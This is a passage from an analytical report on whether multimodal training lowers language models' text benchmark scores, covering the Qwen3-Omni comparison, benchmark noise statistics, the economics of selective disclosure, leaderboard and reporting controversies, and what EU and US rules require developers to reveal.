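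In this near-zero result, Wu and colleagues measured only the effect of seeing the pictures, which is one part of how multimodal training affects text performance. Both models in a pair spent the same share of their training on image documents, and both learned from the captions. The difference between them therefore cannot show whether ordinary text would have helped more than those documents, so multimodal training could still reduce text performance.

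### The Qwen3-Omni controlled study

Alibaba's study for Qwen3-Omni, from September 2025, is the largest published attempt to build a proper text-only counterpart. Its text-only, vision-only and multimodal (Omni) models each had 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. Alibaba tested them before post-training, which removes one common source of confusion. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* gives text scores for the text-only and Omni models on 13 tests:

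| Test | Text-only | Omni | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPlus (short programs) | 69.70 | 73.96 | +4.26 |
| CRUX-O (predicting a program's output) | 66.94 | 69.06 | +2.12 |
| SuperGPQA (specialist knowledge) | 38.24 | 40.14 | +1.90 |
| MGSM (school maths in several languages) | 78.75 | 79.93 | +1.18 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 90.83 | 91.36 | +0.53 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 81.24 | 81.69 | +0.45 |
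| MMLU-Redux (corrected MMLU) | 80.17 | 80.60 | +0.43 |
| MBPP (basic programming) | 72.60 | 72.60 | 0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic knowledge) | 61.81 | 61.57 | −0.24 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 83.79 | 83.53 | −0.26 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 60.84 | 60.42 | −0.42 |
| INCLUDE (exam questions in many languages) | 65.17 | 64.73 | −0.44 |
| MultiPL-E (several programming languages) | 65.75 | 64.79 | −0.96 |

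The Omni model scored higher on seven tests, lower on five and the same on one. The average change is +0.7 points, or +0.4 without EvalPlus. Based on the variation between tests, the average has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the results are consistent with no true effect. Alibaba likewise reports no measurable gain in language ability from adding images or audio, though it also writes more generally that joint training lets different media improve one another.

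The study is good evidence against a large loss at this size. The strength of that evidence depends on what Alibaba held constant, and the company's description is hard to follow. Alibaba says that the Omni model used the same text and vision data as the single-medium models, that extra audio and audiovisual data were the "sole differentiating factor", and that all the models had "exactly matched training compute".

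The text-only model had neither images nor audio, so audio is not the only difference between it and the Omni model. If both models went through the same text the same number of times, the Omni model must have used more computation in total, because it also processed images and audio. For the totals to match, either the Omni model processed less text or the text-only model repeated its text more often.

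Alibaba says it adjusted the sampling so that each medium had the same effective number of passes through its data. This suggests that the comparison matched tokens, and "matched training compute" may refer to the computation spent on each medium separately. The result would then agree with *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, which reports small gains at matched tokens.

The result is much more impressive if Alibaba matched total compute. Text made up only 0.57 trillion of the roughly 2 trillion tokens in the main pretraining stage of the released Qwen3-Omni. If the study used a similar mixture, a text-only model with the same total compute would have processed more than three times as much text as the Omni model, yet the Omni model would have performed about as well. Alibaba does not give token counts for the study, so readers cannot tell whether it matched total compute.

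The results for the released models are less favourable. Alibaba built these models from existing Qwen3 weights and compared them with text-only counterparts of the same size. The Instruct version scored lower than its counterpart on 10 of 11 text tests, and its average score was 3.5 points lower. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, it scored 76.0, compared with 90.0 for the text-only model. The Thinking version scored lower on 11 of 12 tests, and its average score was 3.7 points lower. On the AIME 2025 maths contest, it scored 73.7, compared with 85.0 for its text-only counterpart.

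These losses don't contradict the controlled study. The released models and their siblings had different post-training. That difference may explain why the siblings scored higher, or multimodal training may have caused a loss that appears only after post-training. The controlled study doesn't show which explanation is right because it tested only base models, which few customers use.

### How the choice of tests changes the answer

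The 13 results from the controlled study can also support different claims, depending on which are reported. The Omni model's five best changes average +2.0 points, while the five tests on which it fell average −0.5. A developer that reported only five tests could therefore make multimodal training look clearly beneficial or slightly harmful, using accurate scores from a fair comparison.

Picking the best results produces an apparent gain even when there is no real one. Suppose multimodal training had no effect on any of 13 tests, and chance moved each result with a standard deviation of one point. The five best changes would still average a gain of about 0.9 points. This false gain grows with the number of tests a developer runs before choosing.

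A developer can unintentionally choose tests that understate the loss. On MMLU-Redux and GPQA, two familiar tests, the released Qwen3-Omni Instruct model's average loss was only about half its average across all 11 tests.

A developer can select among models in a similar way, by training or tuning several versions, testing them all and publishing the best score. If it compares that version with a text-only model it trained only once, the multimodal model has had more chances to get a high score by luck.

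### How many questions does it take to see a small effect?

A benchmark contains a sample of the questions its creators could have asked. A model that scores 86% on one set might score 84% or 88% on another of equal difficulty. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a test with *n* questions and a share *p* of correct answers, it is

*standard error = √(p · (1 − p) / n)*

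GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so at a score of 86% the standard error is √(0.86 × 0.14 / 198) = 0.025, or 2.5 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 91%. If multimodal training changed the text score by one or two points, the change would be too small to distinguish from sampling error.

The difference between two models' scores carries the uncertainty of both, but comparing their answers to the same questions, one by one, can reduce it. Similar models tend to get the same questions wrong, so an unusually hard set affects both scores alike. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of the difference in such a paired comparison is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score.

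The table applies the formula and this rule to two models scoring around 86%, each tested once. The last two columns show how large a difference must be to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The figures are approximate for a test as short as AIME.

| Test | Questions | Standard error of one score | Difference needed, separate scores | Difference needed, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
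| AIME (one year) | 30 | 6.3 | 17.6 | 12.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

A paired comparison at this score needs about 1,160 questions to distinguish a 2-point difference from noise. Of the three tests, only MMLU-Pro is long enough, but it measures academic knowledge, which multimodal training seems to affect less than contest maths or exact formatting. Tests of the more vulnerable skills are often short.

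A paired comparison also requires each model's result on every question, so readers who have only the two published averages must use the wider margin of error. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing models, reanalysed a public ranking of many models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant after allowing for the number of comparisons.

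### What repeated runs can fix

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so developers often run a test several times and average the scores. Averaging reduces the noise from varying answers, but not the noise from the choice of questions.

Wang illustrates this with two models that each give the same answers every time they are run. On 100 true-or-false questions, one gets 50 right and the other 52. The gap would be 2 points on every rerun, but the standard deviation from the choice of questions is about 5 points, so the first model could easily come out ahead on another 100 questions. A company that reports a tiny variation over 16 runs has shown that the score is repeatable on those questions, but not that the model would do equally well on similar ones.

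Repeated runs are still worthwhile because the variation in answers is often the larger source of noise when two models take the same test. HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, shows how much one can gain. For typical models that solve about half the problems, Wang calculates these thresholds for a difference that chance is unlikely to explain:

| Method | Difference needed |
|---|---|
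| Separate scores, one run | 11 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 2–4 points |

With a good design, even a short test can detect an effect of a few points, but detecting a one-point effect still takes a longer test or the combined results of several tests.

Training also involves chance. Two models with the same recipe can score slightly differently because they started from different random weights or saw the data in a different order. Retesting a finished model does not show this, and most of the comparisons above involve one training run on each side. Repeating a full pretraining run to measure this variation would be very expensive, so small published text effects have some unmeasured uncertainty.

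### Prompts and reasoning effort

The test setup can change a score by as much as multimodal training does. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures (temperature controls how random the answers are). Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. On such a short test, that difference was not statistically significant, and scores varied over a similar range even when the setup stayed the same. Developers use different versions of the test, so part of the gap between two published scores may come from the setup.

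Two reported scores for the same model on the same test can differ by 10 points. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it reported 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with an uncertainty of 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the difference to test settings, but couldn't find the exact cause because organisations that run such tests often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

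Prompt wording matters less on some tests. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested four versions of the prompt on MMLU questions, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. The choice of questions caused far more of the uncertainty than the wording did. But this 1.4-point range is as large as many of the text effects developers report, and adding more questions does not reduce error from the prompt.

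When another language model grades the answers, the choice of grader can affect the score more than anything else. In a safety test, Messing found that differences between three graders accounted for about 44% of the uncertainty in the average score. In that test and another on political leanings, the usual standard errors were 53–70% too small because they ignored such choices. This affects text benchmarks that require judging quality, such as creative writing, more than multiple-choice tests with a fixed answer key.

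Using the same setup for both models removes much of this error, but not all, because a particular prompt may suit one model better than the other. Testing both models with several prompts would show whether the result depends on the wording.

Reasoning effort needs the same care. Wizwand's *Scientific Question Answering on GPQA*, a page that collects published results, lists scores from August 2025 at two settings:

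| Model | Low effort | High effort | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.2 | 82.4 | +3.2 |
| o3 | 75.4 | 79.9 | +4.5 |
| o4-mini | 69.4 | 74.6 | +5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.1 | 79.5 | −0.6 |

These models are now old, and some of the differences are within the noise of a short test. But the three OpenAI models gained between 3 and 5 points from a setting that requires no new training. If a developer compared a new multimodal model's score at high effort with an older text model's score at low effort, the difference in effort alone could hide a text loss of several points.

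## Should readers take silence as a sign of bad results?

A developer that finds multimodal training improved text performance has good reason to publish the result, because customers want to know that a model with image and sound input is still good at text. A company that had trained a text-only counterpart and found that the multimodal model scored two points higher could reassure them by reporting the difference. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish dozens of other scores, so perhaps they omit this comparison because the result is bad.

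Silence is only weak evidence that multimodal training hurt a closed model's text performance. Economists have studied the practice of inferring bad results from silence, and it is sound under strict conditions, but closed models meet few of them.

### If every developer had a result

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that buyers can sometimes infer from a seller's silence that its product is of the worst possible quality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every developer has measured how multimodal training changed its model's text performance, and that the effects range evenly from −6 to +4 points. Suppose also that readers know both the range and that every developer has measured. If nobody publishes, readers expect the average, −1, so every developer with a result above −1 gains by publishing. Once those developers publish, readers expect an average of −3.5 from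 the rest. Developers between −3.5 and −1 then gain by publishing too, which lowers the expectation for those still silent to −4.75. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer at −6 has nothing to gain by publishing.

The argument assumes that publishing has no downside for a developer, and that a developer can stay silent but cannot lie. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, cites an auditor as something that might keep a seller honest. Claims about text effects have no such safeguard, because outsiders cannot test a version trained without multimodal data if only the developer has it. Even ordinary scores rarely come from more than one source. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that organises published test results, covers 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, and for 98.2% of them only one party had reported a result. If readers can't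 check a claimed gain, publishing it does less for the developer's reputation, so a developer with a good result has less reason to publish it.

### If some developers never measured the effect

Unravelling also assumes that everyone has a result. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if some sellers have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none, a seller with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

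Suppose the range of effects is the same, but only half of developers have measured theirs. Those with a result publish it if it is above some threshold *t* and otherwise stay silent. A developer whose result equals *t* must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so *t* must equal the effect that readers expect when they see silence.

Two groups are silent. Half of all developers never measured, and their average effect is −1. Of the other half, a share (*t* + 6)/10 have results below *t*, with an average of (*t* − 6)/2. The average over both groups is therefore

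*t* = [½ · (−1) + ½ · (*t* + 6)/10 · (*t* − 6)/2] / [½ + ½ · (*t* + 6)/10]

This simplifies to *t*² + 32*t* + 56 = 0, and the solution within the range is −1.86. Readers who see silence should expect an effect of about −1.9 instead of −1. About 41% of the developers with a result hide it, and their average effect is −3.9. But they make up only 29% of the silent developers, because the rest have no result to report.

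The answer depends heavily on how many developers have a result:

| Share of developers with a result | Effect to expect from a silent developer | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.1 | 5% |
| 25% | −1.4 | 13% |
| 50% | −1.9 | 29% |
| 90% | −3.6 | 68% |
| 99% | −5.1 | 90% |

A developer that has measured the effect but wouldn't publish the result, good or bad, counts the same as one with no result, because its silence doesn't depend on what it found. If half of developers have measured the effect and half of those keep all such results private, the 25% row applies, and silence lowers the estimate by only about 0.4 points.

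### Are readers suspicious enough?

These calculations assume that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people do so in a laboratory game where a sender could reveal information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback.

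In the example, more developers would hide their results if readers were credulous. If readers kept expecting −1 from silent developers, every developer with a result below −1 would stay silent, instead of only those below −1.9. The true average among silent developers would be about −1.8, so readers would overestimate it by about 0.8 points.

When a developer doesn't report how multimodal training affected a model's text performance, its customers seldom find out whether it withheld the result or never measured it. They therefore have little feedback to learn from, unlike players in a repeated game, who can find out what the other player was hiding and adjust.

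### Why a developer might withhold a good result

Publishing can harm a developer even when the result is good, and Robert Verrecchia added this kind of harm to the theory in 1983. In the earlier case, where every developer has a result, if publishing does as much harm as a two-point drop in readers' estimate, only developers with results above −2 publish. Readers should then expect an average result of −4 from the 40% that stay silent. If the harm is equivalent to a drop of five points or more, nobody publishes, and readers learn nothing from silence.

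The main drawback of publishing the effect on text performance is probably that rivals would learn from it. An ablation that shows how a given mixture of text, images and video affects text scores would help them decide how to train their own models. A developer whose mixture improved text scores would have the most to protect.

A related argument about safety warnings appears in the work of Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. In this mathematical model, a laboratory has checkable evidence that its system is dangerous. A warning lets others defend themselves, but a rival may infer that the laboratory has made progress and speed up its own research. The laboratory publishes if preparing the warning costs less than

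*b* − *Kx*

where *b* is the benefit of publishing, *x* is the chance that the rival speeds up, and *K* is what the laboratory loses if that happens. *K* is larger for a more advanced laboratory, which has more of a lead to lose. Suppose *b* is 2, *x* is 2/7 and the cost of preparing a warning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 6. If *K* is 3 for advanced laboratories and 1 for others, the advanced ones publish 19% of their findings and the others 29%. Among laboratories with such evidence, the silent ones are therefore more likely to be advanced. Silence alone is not a sign of progress, though, because the rival can't tell whether a silent laboratory has found anything, and dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects.

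Ding's result is theoretical, and news of a text effect differs from a safety warning. But rivals do react to hints of progress. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about how fluids flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

There are also simpler explanations for silence. The developer may never have trained a full-size text-only counterpart, or it may regard its system card as a place for safety results. Some developers have said things that support these explanations:

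| Possible reason | What a developer has said |
|---|---|
| A counterpart costs too much | Alibaba said it was too expensive to repeat its Qwen3-Omni comparison at every model size |
| Details would help rivals | OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 cited competition, as well as safety, for leaving out the architecture, data and training method |
| The document has another purpose | xAI described the tests in its Grok 4 Fast card as covering abuse, worrying tendencies and dangerous knowledge |

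None of these statements explains why the effect on text in particular goes unreported. The cost argument is also weaker for small models. Google ran small-scale ablations for the first Gemini models, which could have given it an estimate of the text effect without a second full-size run. The estimate might not hold for the released model, which is a legitimate reason not to publish it.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

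The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model on the site and published only the score of the version they chose to release.

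By the researchers' count, Meta had 27 private models on the site between January and March 2025, when it was about to release Llama 4. Google had 10 in the same period, mostly versions of its closed Gemini models. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate vision leaderboard.

The team entered the same small model twice under different names to show how much scores can differ by luck alone. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

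LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this. It says in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that in March 2024 it published its policy on testing unreleased models, that any provider could enter as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it publishes scores only for models available to the public. It also correctly points out that the scores of the two identical entries lie within each other's margins of error. But a developer that can choose between two such scores will still tend to publish the higher one, even though the difference is due to chance.

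The size of the gain is disputed. In their simulations, Singh and colleagues report about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary, but about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. LMArena replies that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. It still promised that when a provider had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected another 2,000 votes.

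The software developer Simon Willison found LMArena's first reply disappointing because it didn't address the main complaint, that vendors could enter dozens of models and publish only the best score. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

New votes can correct a Chatbot Arena score that was too high by chance, but a published score on a fixed test such as MMLU-Pro will still include any such error.

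A second problem arose with Llama 4, when Meta entered a special version of the model in the Arena. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the company explained that it had been experimenting. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had also said that he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so his account may not be first-hand. Llama 4 is also an open-weight model, which outsiders can download and test.

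### Withheld papers and unannounced changes

Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* summarises a Financial Times article in which researchers said that the company had held back both work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Protecting Google's image therefore can't be the whole explanation. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that papers of possible interest to competitors had to pass a stricter review. If the researchers are right, a closed developer has withheld unfavourable results, but neither summary identifies a specific result or mentions the effect of multimodal training on text.

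*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) directly measured omissions in how AI companies report changes to their safety frameworks. These documents set out how a company will test for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. The study traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and checked whether the company's own account of each revision identified the changes. The companies failed to identify 64% of the material changes by a strict standard, and 30% by a lenient one that accepts a vague mention.

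Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. By the strict standard, companies did not identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu notes that large organisations can omit changes innocently, because the people who write the summary know only about the changes they intended. That alone would not explain why companies omit weakenings more often.

The difference is real, but it is only a modest guide to any single omission. If a reader knows only that a commitment changed, the chance that it became weaker is 75%. If the reader also knows that the company did not identify the change, the chance rises to about 80%. The coding also has limits, because an AI system made the first pass, Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the rows, and no second person coded them independently.

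### What happens in clinical trials

Selective reporting can be measured better in medicine, because researchers must usually register what a trial will measure before it starts. This includes its primary outcomes, which are the main results it sets out to measure, and its secondary outcomes, which are the others. Others can then compare the published results with the plan. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this in *COMPare* for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015.

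| What the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Planned primary outcomes reported correctly | 74 of 97 (76%) |
| Planned secondary outcomes reported correctly | 450 of 818 (55%) |
| New outcomes added without saying so | 365, or 5.4 per trial |
| Trials that needed a correction letter | 58 of 67 (87%) |
| Correction letters that the journals published | 23 of 58 (40%) |

All five journals had endorsed a standard that requires authors to report every planned outcome and declare any change. Goldacre and colleagues counted a declared change as correct reporting, so these figures cover only changes that readers could not see from the article.

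The team did not judge the authors' motives, and many omissions were probably careless or made to save space. Other studies have examined whether the changes favoured particular results. An earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite covered 27 studies, in which a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. In the eight that examined statistical significance, switching outcomes favoured significant results in half of the trials. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a more recent review, describes a 2024 study of stroke trials in which authors tended to omit negative findings and add positive ones.

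Researchers often omit outcomes even where rules forbid it, and they omit bad results more often than good ones, but a missing outcome is far from proof of a bad result. In medicine, readers can at least check the trial registry to see that the outcome was planned. When a report on a closed model leaves out the effect on text performance, readers usually can't tell whether the developer ever planned to measure it.

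### How far should silence move a reader?

These sources show that AI companies sometimes choose which results to publish, and that the results they leave out can be disproportionately bad. None of the sources shows that a closed developer measured a text loss and hid it. Silence therefore justifies some suspicion, but it should only slightly raise a reader's estimate that text performance got worse.

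Recent open models suggest that multimodal training changes average text scores by between about −2 and +1 points. Suppose closed models are spread evenly across that range. A reader would then start by expecting a change of −0.5. If half of developers have a result and would publish a good one, the reader should lower that estimate to about −0.8 when a developer reports nothing. If only a quarter do, the estimate should fall to about −0.6. Most benchmarks could not detect a change that small. The range of −6 to +4 in the earlier example is more realistic for a single vulnerable skill, such as contest maths. There, the reader should lower the estimate by between about 0.4 and 0.9 points.

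The longer a developer stays silent, the more likely it is that the developer doesn't measure the effect or never publishes it. In the example with half of developers measuring, a developer that measured every release would publish 59% of its results. If its results varied independently from one model to the next, the chance of five silent releases in a row would be about 1%. But a developer that used a similar recipe each time could have had bad results each time, so repeated silence doesn't rule out that it is hiding them.

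An omission is more suspicious when the developer has published the test before and could easily run it again, because it is then much less likely that the developer never measured the result. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni lost 5.0 points on a long-document test, and the company's text table for the next Omni model included no long-document tests. Alibaba may have dropped them to concentrate on software engineering and office work. But readers have more reason to ask about those missing scores than about scores for a text-only version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI may never have trained.

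## What do present rules and reporting standards require?

The main AI laws of the European Union, California and New York do not require developers of closed models to tell the public how multimodal training affected text performance, and neither do the leading voluntary standards. The EU comes closest to requiring developers to report this effect, because its regulators can ask for training details that the public never sees.

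### What EU regulators can see

The EU's AI Act requires developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document each model's "training and testing process and the results of its evaluation" and give this documentation to regulators on request (European Commission, *Article 53*). They must also give some information to companies that build products on the model. The article requires them to publish only one document about the model, a summary of its training data.

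*Annex XI*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists what the documentation must contain. Every developer covered by this duty must describe the training data, the training process and the reasons for its main design choices. Only developers of models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, must add a detailed account of their evaluations and results.

A developer that chose its share of images after running an ablation might mention the result among its reasons, but the annex doesn't require an ablation. "The results of its evaluation" most naturally means results for the model on sale, so the phrase probably doesn't cover a separate text-only counterpart.

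Most leading Western developers have agreed to show their compliance through a voluntary code. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the signatories, but not Alibaba. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show another way that it meets the transparency rules.

The transparency chapter, by Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, contains a Model Documentation Form. These are the fields that bear most closely on the text effect, with the groups entitled to see each one:

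| Field | What the developer enters | EU AI Office | National regulators | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output modalities | Media the model accepts and produces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data type | Media in the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model dependencies | Models already on the market that it modifies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training process | Main stages, methods and design choices, in about 400 words | Yes | Yes | No |
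| Decision rationale | How and why it made the key choices, in about 200 words | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of data points | Size of the data, for example in tokens or hours of video | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
| Scope of the data | Subjects, languages and media covered, in about 200 words | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training computation | Number of operations | To two significant figures | To the nearest power of ten | No |

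The form has no field for evaluation results. The most likely place for a developer to mention multimodal training's effect on text performance is the decision rationale, but that section has to cover all the key training choices in 200 words. A developer could write that it chose its data mixture to balance performance across media, without giving any scores.

The amount of data might help a regulator more. If the developer gave separate figures for text, images and sound, the AI Office could work out roughly how much of the data was text. It could then use a formula like that of Liew and colleagues to make a very rough estimate of how multimodal training affected text performance. However, the form doesn't clearly require separate figures.

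The field on dependencies covers only models "previously placed on the market", so a developer can leave out a text-only backbone that it trained but never sold. The public summary of training data has a similar limit. Anthropic's answer of "Not applicable" for Claude Opus 5 therefore doesn't rule out an unreleased text-only backbone.

Regulators receive information from the completed form only on request. The AI Office must give a legal basis and purpose for each request, and may ask only for the items it strictly needs. National regulators must make their requests through the AI Office, and would do so mainly when checking a high-risk product built on someone else's model. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into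 regulated products. National regulators will probably have little reason to ask before then.

Anyone who receives the information must keep trade secrets confidential. The code only encourages developers to consider publishing it.

### What business customers can ask for

Companies that build products on a model have a separate right to information. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists what they must receive, which includes the model's architecture, the media it handles and the type and origin of its training data, but not test results.

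Under the code, these companies can also request anything else they need for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The developer normally has 14 days to reply and can protect its trade secrets.

A software company could use this right to ask whether image training had weakened the model's text ability. The developer could reasonably answer that the company can test the model's abilities itself and doesn't need to know how a model trained without images would have performed. If the company did get an answer, it might have to keep it confidential.

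### Reports on systemic risk

Developers of the most capable models also send the AI Office a Model Report without being asked, usually by the time they release the model. According to the code's safety and security chapter, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the report must contain all evaluation results that help explain the model's systemic risks. It must also compare scores across model versions and test settings, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

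A loss of two points in contest maths would hardly count as a systemic risk, so the developer could leave it out. But a developer that found that video training greatly improved reasoning in text might have to tell the AI Office. One of the chapter's examples of a development that could change the overall level of risk is the discovery of scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve a model's capabilities. The reports could therefore include gains in text performance more often than losses.

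The public sees less than the AI Office does. Developers commit to publishing summaries of these reports only "as necessary".

### Could the Commission demand the answer?

The European Commission gained its main powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can now demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the AI Office could engage with developers only informally before the Commission gained these powers.

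The European Commission can request a developer's documentation and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance, according to its *Article 91* page. A panel of scientific experts can also ask the Commission to request information for the panel's work. Developers can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, which makes their answers more reliable than a marketing claim.

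The Commission would still have to explain why it needed to know how image training affected text performance, since these provisions do not require a developer to preserve a model's text ability. It would have a better case if the developer's documentation said that image training had not harmed text performance, because officials could then ask for the evidence to check that the documentation was accurate.

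Access to the released model wouldn't be enough to measure how multimodal training affected its text performance without a text-only counterpart for comparison. Even if the developer had trained one and handed over the scores, confidentiality rules could keep them from the public.

### The public summary of training data

The wide ranges in OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra come from the European Commission's template. The *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) offers only three size ranges for each medium. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so a developer could increase its text data from 5 billion to 5 trillion tokens and still report the same range.

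Exact totals would not fully solve this problem, because the template covers the data as they stand before training. A developer may then train the model on some material several times and on other material only once, so the size of the collection doesn't show the mixture the model learned from.

The Commission deliberately kept the ranges wide to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, which seldom requires knowing the ratio of text to images. The Commission also hopes the summaries will help researchers assess models' limitations, but they are too vague to show how multimodal training affects text performance.

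Developers could use the template's boxes for voluntary comments to report how multimodal training affects text performance. Some older models may not have a summary yet, because developers have until August 2027 to publish one for any model they put on the EU market before August 2025.

### California, New York and the federal government

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers to publish a short report when they release a new frontier model. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, intended uses, and supported languages and output media. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. They can put all this in a system card.

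The Californian report reveals less about multimodal training than the EU form does. A model that accepts photographs but replies only in writing has one output medium, text, so its developer could comply without mentioning that it had trained the model on images. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but this doesn't cover a claim that image training left text ability intact.

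New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It focuses on severe harm and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It does not require them to compare a model's text scores with those of a text-only counterpart.

The federal government's 2026 framework for examining leading models before release is voluntary. It gives officials early access to a model but doesn't make the test results public. Under the framework, officials could learn how multimodal training affects text performance only if the developer chose to share a comparison it had already made.

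### How transparent are developers in practice?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies disclose, whether or not the law requires it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies by how many of 100 indicators they satisfied. Each indicator covers whether a company has disclosed a particular fact. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use after release.

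The researchers asked companies to submit reports on their own practices. Seven did, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six. Companies could then clarify their practices and disclose more.

A company could score 100 without revealing the text effect. These indicators come closest:

| Indicator | What the company must disclose | What readers would still lack |
|---|---|---|
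| Basic model properties | Input and output media, size, components and architecture | How the media affected text scores |
| Model dependencies | Models from which it derived this one | Comparable scores for those models |
| Capabilities evaluation | Test results, published at release | Scores for a text-only counterpart |
| Mitigations efficacy | The measured impact of safeguards added in post-training | The measured impact of multimodal training |
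| Data replicability and code access | Enough detail to recreate the data, and code to train the model | The money to train a counterpart |

The Index has no indicator for how training on images and sound changed a model. The closest in form is the indicator on mitigations, where a company gets credit for reporting how one part of training changed the model.

Stanford CRFM's website for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored nothing for basic information about the model itself. They may still have disclosed which media their models accept. The indicator on basic properties also requires the model's size and architecture, so a company that discloses the media but not the size gets no credit.

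A company with a low score may still have reported the text effect. Alibaba scored only 26, while the average was about 41. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) assessed the company on Qwen 3, but Alibaba has published some of the most useful text comparisons available, for its Omni models.

### Did transparency really fall?

The average score on the Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Part of the 2025 fall comes from changes in the Index. The team used the same 100 indicators in 2023 and 2024, then replaced or revised many of them and made several harder to meet. In announcing the results, Stanford University (2025) tells readers to keep the new criteria in mind.

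The 2025 edition also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5. The other nine companies averaged about 49. Excluding the four additions removes roughly half of the apparent fall, though the 2024 average also included companies that the team did not score in 2025.

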